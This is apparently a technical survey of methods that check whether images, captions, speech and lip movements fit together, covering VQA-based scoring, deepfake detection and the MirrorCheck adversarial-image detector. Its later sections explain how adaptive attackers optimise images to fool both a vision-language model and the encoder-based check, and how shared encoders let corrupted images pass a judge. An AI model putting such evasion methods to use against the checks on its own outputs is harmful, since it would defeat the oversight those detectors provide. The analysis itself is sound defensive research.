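Hu and colleagues compared TIFA's scores for 800 generated images with human ratings from 1 to 5. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. TIFA reached 0.60 and CLIPScore 0.33. Cho and colleagues got 0.57 with DSG's questions and 0.43 with TIFA's when the same VQA model, PaLI, answered both, but TIFA's questions did slightly better with another VQA model.

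Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues report 0.60 with a VQA model called mPLUG, but Cho and colleagues got only 0.35 with mPLUG and TIFA's questions on the same 160 prompts.

### One question for the whole caption

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, skip the splitting. Their VQAScore comes from a single question about the image *I* and the whole text *t*:

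$$\text{VQAScore}(I,t)=P(\text{“Yes”}\mid I,\ \text{“Does this figure show ‘}t\text{’? Please answer yes or no.”})$$

The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", so it distinguishes a confident yes from a doubtful one.

On Winoground, a benchmark in which two captions use the same words in a different order, VQAScore matched both captions to both images on 46% of items, compared with CLIP's 8%. With the same VQA model, TIFA managed 16% and DSG 10%, no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute these low scores to the questions the two methods generate. From "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", DSG produced "is the someone talking on the phone?" The answer is yes for both images in the pair, because splitting the sentence separated the anger from the person on the phone.

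The drawback of VQAScore is that it doesn't show which claim is wrong. It should give a low score for the blue cube and red balls, but wouldn't identify the colours as the problem.

### Captions that deny something

Splitting also causes problems with captions that say something is absent, such as "a street with no cars". A language model may turn this into "Are there any cars?", to which the correct answer is no. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, point out that DSG treats "yes" as the correct answer to every question, as does Soft-TIFA, a later version of TIFA that averages the probability of "yes". Both therefore give a lower score to a picture that correctly shows no cars.

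DEPICT puts each question to the model twice, once with the image and once with only the caption, and measures whether the answers agree. Write *p* and *p̄* for the probabilities of yes and no given the image, and *q* and *q̄* for the probabilities given the caption. The score *a* and weight *w* of a question are

$$a=pq+\bar p\,\bar q,\qquad w=|q-\bar q|$$

Suppose that, for the empty street, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 from the image and 0.95 from the caption, and "yes" the remainder. Then *a* = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, whereas Soft-TIFA would give the question 0.10. The weight is also high (0.90) because the caption clearly answers the question. A question that the caption doesn't answer gets a weight near zero. DEPICT takes the weighted average over all questions, usually about five per caption, and then averages the result with the VQAScore for the whole caption.

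Ramos and colleagues compared the methods using one vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B. The table's first three result columns are rank correlations with human ratings on three collections of generated images. NegBench is a test of choosing the right caption out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Many of its captions describe something as absent.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF | Winoground | NegBench |
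|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5% | 84.7% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5% | 86.9% |

DEPICT agrees best with human ratings on all three collections, but its lead over the next best method is statistically clear only on GenAI-Bench. The choice of model has mattered more than the choice of method. VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.553 with the model Lin and colleagues built in 2024 to 0.698 with Qwen3.5-27B, and DEPICT's more elaborate procedure adds only 0.022. The change of model also raised VQAScore's Winoground result from 46% to 75.5%.

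*DynEval* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model for the task. This model scored 0.802 on TIFA160, higher than any version of DEPICT that Ramos and colleagues tested. DEPICT, run on the same small model that DynEval builds on, did better than DynEval on GenAI-Bench and RichHF but much worse on TIFA160, where it scored 0.691. Such reversals support the warning in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) against relying on a single subset of data.

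A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a usable check, because a check has to decide whether to flag each item. Flagging a caption whenever any of its claims fails would cause too many false alarms. The best VQA model in Hu and colleagues' tests matched human answers only 84.5% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would answer all six questions about the cube and balls correctly for 36% of correct images, and the check would wrongly flag the other 64%. Even a model that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 6%. The check therefore has to tolerate some failed claims, which lets through captions with a single false detail.

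### Real photographs with false captions

All these methods work best when the answer is visible in the image. *KnowVis* (2026) tested generated images whose correctness depends on knowledge of science or human civilisation. For these images, VQAScore's correlation with human labels was only 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the subject and the correlation measure. Asking questions about the specific knowledge involved gave results closer to the human labels.

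News captions are harder to check because they are full of names, dates and places. In a typical out-of-context post, someone attaches a real photograph to a different event. The standard benchmark, *NewsCLIPpings* (2021), imitates this automatically by replacing the photograph in a news item with a similar one from another story. Its material comes from the Guardian, the BBC, the Washington Post and USA Today, and the commonly used subset has about 85,000 image-caption pairs, according to *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025).

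In one pair, the caption reports that the European energy commissioner Günther Oettinger warned about the effect of cuts on industry, but the photograph comes from a story about Scott Brown, an American politician joining a law firm. A model would presumably answer yes to "Is there a man?" To answer "Is he Günther Oettinger?", it must be able to recognize his face, and no photograph can show what he said about industry. Another caption describes a Pakistani army helicopter evacuating flood survivors from a field in Medain, but the photograph's own caption describes flood victims wading towards a boat. A question about the helicopter might expose the mismatch, but if the caption had mentioned only flood victims in Medain, the image alone might contain nothing to contradict it.

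Another reason a similarity score is a poor guide to these pairs is that many of the replacement photographs were chosen using CLIP, so a false pair may well have a high score.

*COSMOS* (2021) compares two captions that have appeared with the same photograph. Its model learns to link a caption to the part of the image it describes. If two captions refer to the same part but have different meanings, the method flags the photograph as out of context. Suppose one post describes a flooded street as Houston in 2017 and another describes the same photograph as Jakarta in 2020. A VQA model may not recognise either city, but the two captions can't both be right. The comparison does not show which caption is false, and it requires a second caption. *Harnessing the Power of Text-image Contrastive Models* (2023), which works on the same task, notes that real-world detection differs because it involves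 checking whether one image fits its one caption.

Retrieval can supply the missing caption. Abdelnabi and colleagues extended *NewsCLIPpings* in 2022 with three kinds of evidence from the web:

- names of people, places and things that an image search associates with the photograph
- captions that accompany the photograph elsewhere
- other photographs that a search for the caption returns

*Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation* describes a detector that uses the names and the captions. The method transfers knowledge from several multimodal models to another model. For the Oettinger pair, an image search might return Scott Brown's name and the original caption about the law firm. The system then only needs to detect that two texts name different people, which is much easier than recognising a face or verifying a quotation.

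Searching the web for a photograph can retrieve an earlier caption, which can then be compared with the new text. The search fails if the photograph has never appeared online before or if it misses the original. The retrieved caption can also be false, especially if the person who wrote the post planted it. A difference in wording doesn't prove deception, because newspapers often reuse an archive photograph of a politician for a new story.

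### Errors in the judge

Every method that asks questions about the image depends on a VQA model's answers, so the model's errors become errors in the check. Older VQA models tended to answer yes too often. Lin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, answered yes to 80% of DSG's Winoground questions whose correct answer was no. If its errors were independent, a model with that error rate would pass both false colours in the cube example 64% of the time.

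Cho and colleagues saw the same tendency in PaLI. It gave images from three text-to-image models scores of 80% to 84%, while people who answered the same questions gave them 59% to 66%. PaLI was wrong on about 40% of counting questions. When asked about writing in an image, it almost always answered yes if the image contained any text. It still ranked the weakest of the three image models last, as people did, so a judge can be useful for comparing models even when it is too unreliable to check a particular detail.

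Judges can also be too strict. GenEval, an older test of text-to-image models, uses an object detector instead of a VQA model. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval had failed, and it accepted 190 of them (84%). GPT-5.5 may have been wrong about some, and the audit didn't cover images that GenEval had passed, but the result suggests that many of the failures were false alarms.

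Newer judges are better, though they vary widely. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), a study of how word order affects the layout of generated images, compared four of them with expert labels on 2,400 outputs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. Anyone setting up a check therefore needs to test the judge on the kind of material it will be used on.

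Such a test can miss errors that the judge shares with the model it is checking. If both have learned that kitchens usually contain a kettle, a captioning model may invent a kettle and the judge may confirm it. DEPICT has a similar weakness because the same model answers from the image and from the caption. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a shared assumption can make a hallucination look like agreement, and suggest using two different models, though this takes more resources. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) takes a similar precaution by reporting scores from two judges from different model families, which answer the same questions. This exposes the quirks of one judge, but not mistakes both have picked up from similar training data.

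An attacker can also exploit a shared image encoder, as in the dog example. Lin and colleagues' own VQA model and LLaVA-1.5 use the same CLIP image encoder, so if one wrote the caption and the other judged it, an image altered to fool that encoder could pass the check. Asking more questions would not help much, because all the answers depend on the same corrupted representation of the image.

The benchmarks behind the correlations above contain generated images and ordinary photographs but no images altered to fool the judge, so they don't measure how often such an attack would succeed. As with adversarial illusions, a judge should be harder to fool if its encoder is unrelated to that of the model it checks, unless the attacker optimises the image against both encoders.

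## Checking whether speech, lips and sound fit together

Speech has to match video much more closely than a caption has to match a photograph, since thousands of different captions could be true of the same photograph. When a speaker's lips close for the *b* in "bank", the sound has to arrive at the same moment. If the soundtrack runs a fifth of a second late, the words and voice are still right, but they no longer match the lip movements.

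Timing also makes it easier to train a strict test. Most of the false pairs in CLIP's training are easy to reject because the caption belongs to an unrelated picture. For speech, developers can create a false pair by combining video with sound from a slightly different moment of the same clip. The face, voice and room stay the same, so the model has to learn the timing.

### Finding the best offset

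SyncNet is a widely used model of this kind. Chung and Zisserman, in *Out of time*, trained it on about 600 hours of BBC broadcasts and made false pairs by shifting the sound by up to two seconds. One network takes 0.2 seconds of video, as five frames cropped to the mouth. Another takes 0.2 seconds of sound, described by the strength of 13 frequency bands at 20 points in time. Each produces an embedding of 256 numbers. SyncNet compares the embeddings by straight-line distance instead of cosine, so a low number means a good match.

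To check a clip, SyncNet works as follows:

1. It takes one window of mouth video and computes its distance to every window of sound up to a second earlier or later.
2. It does the same for other video windows in the clip and averages the distances at each offset.
3. The offset with the smallest average distance is its estimate of the delay.
4. The median distance over all offsets, minus the smallest, is its confidence.

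With *v*ᵢ for the embedding of video window *i*, *a*ᵢ₊ₖ for that of the sound *k* steps later, and *n* for the number of video windows, this is

$$D(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v_i-a_{i+k}\rVert,\qquad k^*=\arg\min_k D(k),\qquad \text{confidence}=\operatorname{median}_k D(k)-D(k^*)$$

If the distance is about 13 at most offsets but dips to 6.5 at an offset of zero, the clip is in sync. If the dip is at 200 milliseconds instead, the sound belongs to these lips but arrives late. If the distance stays near 13 throughout, the sound doesn't match the lips at any offset. The confidence is 6.5 in the first two cases, which is typical of Chung and Zisserman's matching examples, and close to zero in the last. Because the confidence compares a clip with shifted versions of itself, anything about the face or recording that raises all the distances equally cancels out. A similarity score for a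 single photograph and caption doesn't have this correction.

Chung and Zisserman counted an estimate of the offset between sound and video as correct if a person could not notice the remaining error. An average viewer notices when the sound is more than about 125 milliseconds late or 45 milliseconds early. Estimates from a single 0.2-second window were correct only 81% of the time, partly because people pause and a closed mouth gives little to compare. Averaging over a whole clip raised this to more than 99%.

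Newer models need less footage. *PVSync* (2026) compares several models on 3,698 in-the-wild clips of real people, using 12 frames (about half a second) at a time. SyncNet found the correct offset in 80.0% of cases, MTD-VocaLiST, another older model, in 87.4%, and the new model in 92.7%. SyncNet scored lowest even though its own estimates over whole clips defined the correct offsets.

The same confidence score can also be used to check for adversarial perturbations. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) applies it to systems that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. The idea is that changes made to fool the transcription will also weaken the match between the two, which is reasonable if the attacker does not try to preserve that match.

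### Genuine recordings that fail the test

Chung and Zisserman report that sound and picture in television are quite often up to several hundred milliseconds apart. When transmission causes the gap, the picture usually lags behind the sound. Research data has similar faults. *On the Audio-visual Synchronization for Lip-to-Speech Synthesis* (2023) ran SyncNet on three collections of genuine recordings. Two were mostly within 40 milliseconds of perfect sync, but one speaker in the third was off by 200 to 250 milliseconds.

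A constant delay is easy to handle, since the system can shift the sound and test again. Dubbing is harder because a dubbed film and a forged voice-over both put one person's voice over another person's lips, and differ only in whether the audience knows. Chung and Zisserman removed such clips from their training data by discarding pairs that an early version of SyncNet rated as poor matches.

News footage often shows a politician shaking hands while an unseen reporter talks. A check that assumes the visible face is the speaker will raise a false alarm, because the politician's lips won't match the voice. If several faces are visible, SyncNet can pick the one with the highest confidence. On recordings of five speakers, this method's F1 scores, which count both missed speech and false detections, were between 83% and 98% with 10 frames and at least 99.8% with 100. It is therefore more likely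 to assign speech to the wrong person when the dialogue is a short interjection. *Interpretable Convolutional SyncNet* (2024) corrects a video's overall delay and then measures the share of frames that still don't match. It suggests leaving a video out of a speech dataset if that share exceeds about 20%, which is a sensible way to clean a dataset but would be a poor definition of forgery.

### Sounds and mouth shapes

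A phonetic check can identify what is wrong with a particular word, which an offset test can't do. A phoneme is a distinct speech sound, and a viseme is the mouth shape that goes with it. Several phonemes can share a viseme, but *m*, *b* and *p* always require closed lips. In 2020, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues built a detector that tests whether the lips close when these sounds occur.

Suppose a forger changes "a thousand" to "a million" in the soundtrack and leaves the picture alone. The lips should close for the *m*, but they don't. A person can confirm this by looking at a few frames, so this test is more useful as evidence than a distance between embeddings. The test does need an accurately timed transcript and a clear view of the mouth.

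Forgers can also learn to get the lip movements for *m*, *b* and *p* right. *NPVForensics* (2023) describes a collection of synthetic videos in which the lips close properly for these sounds, and therefore tests the remaining sounds, which are harder to fake perfectly. Checking for closed lips still has some value, because *PIA* (2025) found several lip-synced videos in which the mouth shape was wrong for sounds that need them.

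### Learning only from real video

Genuine videos are often slightly out of sync, so *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Chen and Owens, 2023) examines how the delay between sound and picture changes over time. A synchronisation model estimates the delay for each frame, up to 15 frames either way. A real clip with a transmission fault might have a steady delay of 3, 3, 3, 3, while a forged one might have delays of 0, 4, −2, 7.

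A second model learns what sequences of delays look like in real videos, by predicting each one from those before it. In the simplest version, with *x*ᵢ for the delay at frame *i*, the probability of a sequence is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

The detector flags clips to which it assigns a low probability. Feng and colleagues' main version uses the probability of each of the 31 possible delays instead of the single best delay, so it also learns how uncertain the estimates usually are.

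They trained it on tens of thousands of real clips and no fakes, then tested it on FakeAVCeleb, a collection of face and voice forgeries from 2021. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 50%. AVBYOL is a simple method for scoring how well audio and video match, also trained only on real video. LipForensics checks for unnatural mouth movements without using sound, and was trained on other categories of FakeAVCeleb fakes.

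| Type of fake | Feng and colleagues | AVBYOL | LipForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, synthetic voice | 71.6% | 50.0% | – |
| Lip-synced video, real voice | 93.7% | 61.3% | 97.7% |
| Lip-synced video, synthetic voice | 94.1% | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| FaceSwap and lip-sync, synthetic voice | 95.8% | 80.8% | 99.9% |
| FSGAN face swap and lip-sync, synthetic voice | 94.3% | 33.8% | 68.1% |

LipForensics did better on the types of fake that resembled its training data and much worse on one that did not. The detector trained only on real video performed more consistently across types. Its weakest result was for real video with a synthetic voice, although a version trained on a different collection reached 80.5% on that type.

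All four kinds of fake video in the table used the same lip-sync program, Wav2Lip, which *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020) introduced. The results therefore cover less variety than they appear to. They also don't cover face swaps that keep the original voice and mouth movements, and such swaps leave no mismatch between speech and lips to find.

Wav2Lip was trained to get a good SyncNet score. *A Comprehensive Multi-scale Approach for Speech and Dynamics Synchrony* (2023) warns that this biases its SyncNet confidence. A check based on SyncNet would measure how well Wav2Lip had learned what it was trained to do. Feng and colleagues used a different synchronisation model and looked at the pattern of delays, which may be why they could still detect Wav2Lip's output.

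### Silence at the start of a clip

Detectors can score highly on these datasets while relying little on lip movements. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* that fake clips in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, two of the most widely used datasets, begin with a very brief silence. This silence alone separated real clips from fakes almost perfectly. When they removed it, detectors trained on the fakes performed worse, whether they used sound alone or both sound and picture.

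A detector that relies on this silence can ignore the picture, so it does not check whether the sound and picture are consistent. A forger could defeat it by trimming the start of the clip.

Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, found the silence in every type of FakeAVCeleb fake that includes synthetic speech. In DeepSpeak v1, a newer collection, both real and fake clips usually start with silence of mostly similar length. Klemt and colleagues also found that a detector's reliance on the silence depended strongly on how they sampled frames, including whether they trained it on excerpts from random points in each clip.

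Researchers had already seen this problem in audio. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech in which the real recordings had longer silences. A detector trained on FakeAVCeleb to treat silence as a sign of fakery would therefore label ASVspoof's real recordings as fake and its fake ones as real. According to *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), the 2021 ASVspoof competition included hidden tests with the silences removed, and the top systems did worse on them, particularly when the fake speech had been generated from text.

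Smeu and colleagues trained their own detector, AVH-Align, only on real video so that it couldn't learn that fakes start with silence. It uses an existing speech model to embed the sound and the mouth at each moment, and learns to align the two. It still has other weaknesses. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) found that its performance fell drastically on heavily pixelated or colour-inverted video. On *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the results of a version that does learn from fakes differed greatly depending on whether it was trained on FakeAVCeleb or AV-Deepfake1M.

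Another flaw in FakeAVCeleb makes detectors trained on fakes look better than they are. The usual test leaves one type of fake out of training to measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar fakes. Klemt and colleagues point out that several of the types use Wav2Lip, so a detector may have been trained on fakes made with the same program as those it is tested on. This applies to LipForensics in the table above.

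### Finding a single altered word

*AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection, with about 2.05 million clips of 7,109 people. About 1.42 million of the clips are fake. Most of the forgeries are small edits in which a language model picks words to insert, delete or replace so that the sentence means the opposite, and other models generate the new speech and lip movements. Cai and colleagues then simulate the kinds of damage that occur online, such as blur, compression, echo and dropped frames. Because the damage is simulated, the results may not carry over to clips that have actually circulated.

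In a 2025 competition, the best team reached an area under the ROC curve of 97.8% on the main test set, compared with 55.1% for a basic image classifier. This is a strong result because the test fakes came from different people and generators than the training fakes. But competitors could use any flaw in the sound or picture, so we can't tell from the score how much checking the match between them contributed.

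Finding the altered words was harder. The best team's average precision was 77.9% when a predicted segment had to overlap the actual altered segment by at least half, and 34.3% when the overlap had to be at least 95%. BA-TFD+, an older method, had scored 96.3% on an earlier dataset under the half-overlap rule but scored 14.0% here.

This matters for offset tests because they gain much of their accuracy by averaging. The clips average about eight seconds, so a replaced word lasting 0.4 seconds affects about 5% of a clip, and even a bad lip match there will barely change the overall score. A check for this kind of forgery has to examine short stretches separately, but the test is least reliable on a single window.

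### Sound and picture generated together

Lip-sync programs fit new mouth movements to a given voice, but some newer systems generate the whole video and its soundtrack together. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) names Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 as commercial systems that do this with natural lip movements and sound effects. Such videos contain no original recording that a fake part could fail to match, so a mismatch appears only if the generator makes a mistake.

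Generators still make such mistakes. In *BRITE*'s (2026) tests on implausible scenes, the sound often seemed only loosely matched to the picture. Sora 2 scored 0.55 for synchronisation and Veo 3.1 scored 0.63. Both did better on whether the sound itself was right, scoring 0.76 and 0.69 respectively.

The errors also depend on the content. *VABench* (2025) scored Sora 2's timing (lower is better) at 0.47 for music and 0.61 for human sounds, but between 0.73 and 0.83 for animals, surroundings and other scenes. For these generators, checking whether a footstep or a dog's bark is in time may be more productive than concentrating on speech.

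All these figures measure the quality of generated video. They show that some synchronisation cues survive, but calculating a detection rate would also require scores for real clips and a threshold. *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025) gives more direct evidence about detection, with examples of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 clips that a model recognised as generated when it had the sound but judged real when it did not. These are individual cases, so they show only that sound can help.

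There is better evidence on a cruder test of whether sound and picture have similar content. *Less is More* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) embedded both with a single model and treated low similarity as a sign of forgery. The area under the ROC curve was 82.5% on FakeAVCeleb but 40.3% on MVAD, a collection that goes beyond talking faces. The MVAD result is worse than guessing because the fakes tended to match better than the real clips.

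This makes sense for ordinary video, since someone may put a pop song over a holiday film, while a generator asked for a beach will usually add the sound of waves. Reversing the test would give an area of only 59.7%, so a good match isn't a strong sign of a fake either. MVAD includes clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3, but also many whose sound came from a separate model, so the 40.3% isn't a result for joint generation alone. The test also ignores exact timing, which might still reveal some of these fakes.

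Hu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *MVAD*, tested more specialised detectors on talking avatars, which a model animates to fit a real voice. They trained AVH-Align, LipFD (a lip-sync detector from *Lips Are Lying*, 2024) and AVFF (which learns how sound and picture normally correspond) on one avatar generator and tested them on three others. Accuracy was between 48% and 50%, no better than guessing, and AVH-Align flagged practically every clip, real or fake. On real video with generated sound, AVFF reached 76%.

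Because of their result, Peng and colleagues stopped comparing the picture with the sound. Their detector checks each separately for signs of generation and reports the higher of the two probabilities. It came first in a 2026 competition on detecting generated video and sound. It can flag a fake whose sound and picture match perfectly, as long as at least one still has traces of the generator.

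## Rebuilding the input image from the model's caption

The checks described so far compare items of different modalities directly, such as a caption with a photograph or a voice with lip movements. A reconstruction check first converts one item into the other's modality. Fares and colleagues' detector, MirrorCheck, turns the model's caption into an image and compares it with the input image.

### From image to caption and back

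Write *F* for the model that needs protection, *G* for the text-to-image generator and *E* for an image encoder. MirrorCheck has four steps:

1. *F* describes the input image *x*, which gives a caption *t* = *F*(*x*).
2. *G* draws a new image from the caption, *x*′ = *G*(*t*).
3. *E* embeds both images, and the check computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
4. The check flags *x* if the similarity is below a threshold *τ*.

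In one line, it flags the input when

$$\cos\bigl(E(x),\,E(G(F(x)))\bigr)<\tau$$

The defender doesn't have to train anything or know how *F* works, because the check uses only its output.

In one set of tests, clean images had an average similarity of 0.72 to their redrawn versions, and attacked images had an average of 0.41. Both averages are higher than the 0.3 or so that a photograph scores with its true caption, because the same encoder embeds both images and there is no modality gap. A score of 0.41 still doesn't indicate that two images are alike, since two arbitrary photographs average about 0.47 in CLIP.

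Fares and colleagues compare the input image with the regenerated image, not with the caption, because CLIP-style models treat a caption much like an unordered bag of words, which makes a direct image-caption comparison unreliable. They compare embeddings instead of pixels because the generator will never draw the same dog in the same pose, and a pixel comparison would count the difference as a mismatch.

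The first advantage may be smaller than it looks. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator used most often, encodes its prompt with a CLIP text encoder, so it may lose the word order before generating the image. The image encoders had the same kind of training and may share this weakness.

### Accuracy against attackers who ignore the check

Fares and colleagues compared MirrorCheck with ten other detectors on twelve combinations of model and attack, six of which appear in the table. Each test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The CLIP column shows the results of comparing the image directly with the model's answer. CIDER and JailGuard are the jailbreak detectors described earlier, and DPS compares the model's answers for cropped versions of the image. The last two columns show MirrorCheck with fixed components and with randomly chosen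 ones.

| Model attacked | CLIP | CIDER | JailGuard | DPS | MirrorCheck, fixed | MirrorCheck, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| OpenFlamingo | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
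| MiniGPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo were untargeted and the other four were targeted.

Fares and colleagues' results contradict their claim that MirrorCheck "consistently outperforms baseline methods". The better of its two versions came first in nine of the twelve combinations, tied in one and lost in two, and it lost badly on MiniGPT-4.

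The results for the random version are also somewhat inflated. Fares and colleagues tried fifteen settings, varying the number of encoders and the amount of noise, and the comparison uses the best setting's result in ten of the twelve combinations. For LLaVA, results across the fifteen settings ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Someone installing the detector would have to choose a setting without knowing which would do best.

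The problem with MiniGPT-4 seems to be that pictures drawn from its descriptions of clean images were less like the originals than those drawn from UniDiffuser's. Clean images had a similarity score of only 0.65 with MiniGPT-4, compared with 0.76 with UniDiffuser, while attacked images scored about 0.56 on average with both. This may be because MiniGPT-4's descriptions are often too long for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which reads at most 77 tokens, or somewhat over 50 words.

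The accuracy of 0.59 for direct comparison on UniDiffuser is surprisingly low, because the targeted attacks made the model output unrelated captions, which a similarity score usually detects easily. The comparison may have used the same CLIP encoder that the attacker used to prepare the images, in which case the false captions would have scored well. Fares and colleagues don't say which encoder the comparison used.

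MirrorCheck has the same weakness. The accuracy of 0.37 mentioned earlier for one encoder was on this attack, where attacked images scored higher on average (0.81) than clean ones (0.75). With other encoders and generators, its accuracy reached 0.98. The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 may therefore be due more to the choice of encoder than to redrawing the image.

### Random components and their cost

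To avoid depending on one encoder, MirrorCheck can average the similarity over several. With *n* encoders, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(E_k(x),\,E_k(x')\bigr)$$

For each input, the random version picks one generator from a small collection and *n* encoders from a larger one, then adds a little random noise to the weights of each chosen encoder. An attacker can't predict these choices or the noise. An image tuned to one encoder will probably be tested with others, and even if that encoder is chosen, the noise will make it behave slightly differently.

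Fares and colleagues argue that random selection makes an attack computationally intractable. Choosing one of four generators and three of ten encoders gives 480 combinations. But if every encoder is equally likely to be picked, the expected score is the average similarity over all ten, however many the check uses at a time. An image that scores well with all ten encoders will pass with any three of them. The attacker therefore has to fool the whole collection, which is harder than fooling one encoder but far easier than attacking 480 combinations separately.

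The full check takes about 15 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card: 0.2 seconds to write the caption, 5 to generate the image and 10 to compare the two images. CIDER adds about one second, but it was timed on different hardware. Fares and colleagues say that cutting generation from 50 steps to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds with little loss of accuracy, but this figure seems to omit the comparison. Generation would take about one second with 10 steps, which makes 1.2 with the caption, but the comparison would still take 10 seconds unless the defender used fewer encoders or ran them faster.

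### Attackers who know about the check

In the main adaptive test, the attacker had full access to UniDiffuser, the generator and all ten encoders, and looked for a small change *δ* that minimised

$$L_{\text{target}}(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\bigl(1-\bar S(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the attacker's caption. The second is small when the average similarity *S̄* is high, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

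The caption is an obstacle for the attacker because words are discrete and gradients can't pass through them. In a serious attempt at an adaptive attack, Fares and colleagues trained a small network to stand in for this step when computing gradients, and averaged over the check's random choices. They report that the check's accuracy exceeded 98% at every noise level with seven or more encoders, and was close to 95% at the two lower noise levels with three.

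The test was small, though, with only ten pairs of an image and a target caption. An attacker who succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect result on ten images would not rule out a substantial success rate for attacks. Fares and colleagues ran the test three times with different random seeds, which helps average out the check's randomness but doesn't necessarily add new images.

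Researchers have good reason to distrust such results until others have tried to break the defence. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on disrupting the attacker's gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Often the designers' own attack was too weak or didn't target the part of the defence that mattered.

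In 2019, Carlini and several co-authors suggested ways to find out whether an attack is too weak. They recommended running it for longer to see whether it keeps improving, and allowing larger changes to the image, since an attacker with no limit should always succeed. They also recommended trying attacks that don't use gradients, because these may succeed where misleading gradients make the main attack fail.

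Fares and colleagues report none of these for the main test. Their attack ran for 100 steps with a single limit on the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs for 200 to 7,500 steps against an encoder with no defence. The stand-in network also learned only from clean images, so its gradients may be misleading for attacked ones.

The check did much worse in a second adaptive test, reported in the appendix. The attack in this test had a different objective, which pulled the image towards both a picture of the target caption and the picture generated from the model's own output. The table gives the check's accuracy when the attacker knew every encoder in use.

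| Encoders used by the check | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Fares and colleagues describe accuracy in this case as high, but with one encoder it is no better than guessing. All the figures are multiples of 0.05, which suggests the test used only 20 images. Suppose ten were clean and ten attacked, and the check passed nine of the clean ones, roughly as in the ordinary tests. Without noise, eight attacked images would then have got past the check with one encoder, and four with five encoders.

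The defence still has some value. Using more encoders helped in both tests, and adding noise helped in four of the five rows above. Hiding encoders from the attacker also helped, and accuracy was 0.90 when the check used two encoders and the attacker knew neither. Evading the check also made the attack less precise. The average similarity between the caption the attacker wanted and the one the model produced fell from 0.73 in an ordinary attack to between 0.60 and 0.67.

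The two tests differ most with three encoders, where accuracy was close to 95% in the main test and 65% to 75% under the second attack. A defence should be judged by its result against the best attack anyone has tried, so the lower figures are the ones that matter for up to five encoders. Fares and colleagues did not report results for the second attack against seven or ten encoders, where the main test gave its best results.

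They also argue on theoretical grounds that the attacker has contradictory aims. The caption must be very different from the image to do harm, but the picture generated from it must resemble the image to pass the check. These aims would conflict if a person compared the two pictures, but they don't when an encoder does, as Zhang and colleagues' adversarial illusions showed against two architectures at once. In the appendix, they promise a theorem and proof sketch to support the argument but give only a list of informal observations.

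### What a caption leaves out

The appendix is also supposed to cover potential failure cases. It describes none, but some appear in its tables. With the encoder that gave clean UniDiffuser images an average similarity of 0.72, the lowest score for a clean image was 0.24, below the 0.41 average for attacked ones. At the thresholds in the appendix, the average of five encoders wrongly flagged between about 9% and 22% of clean images, depending on the model and attack.

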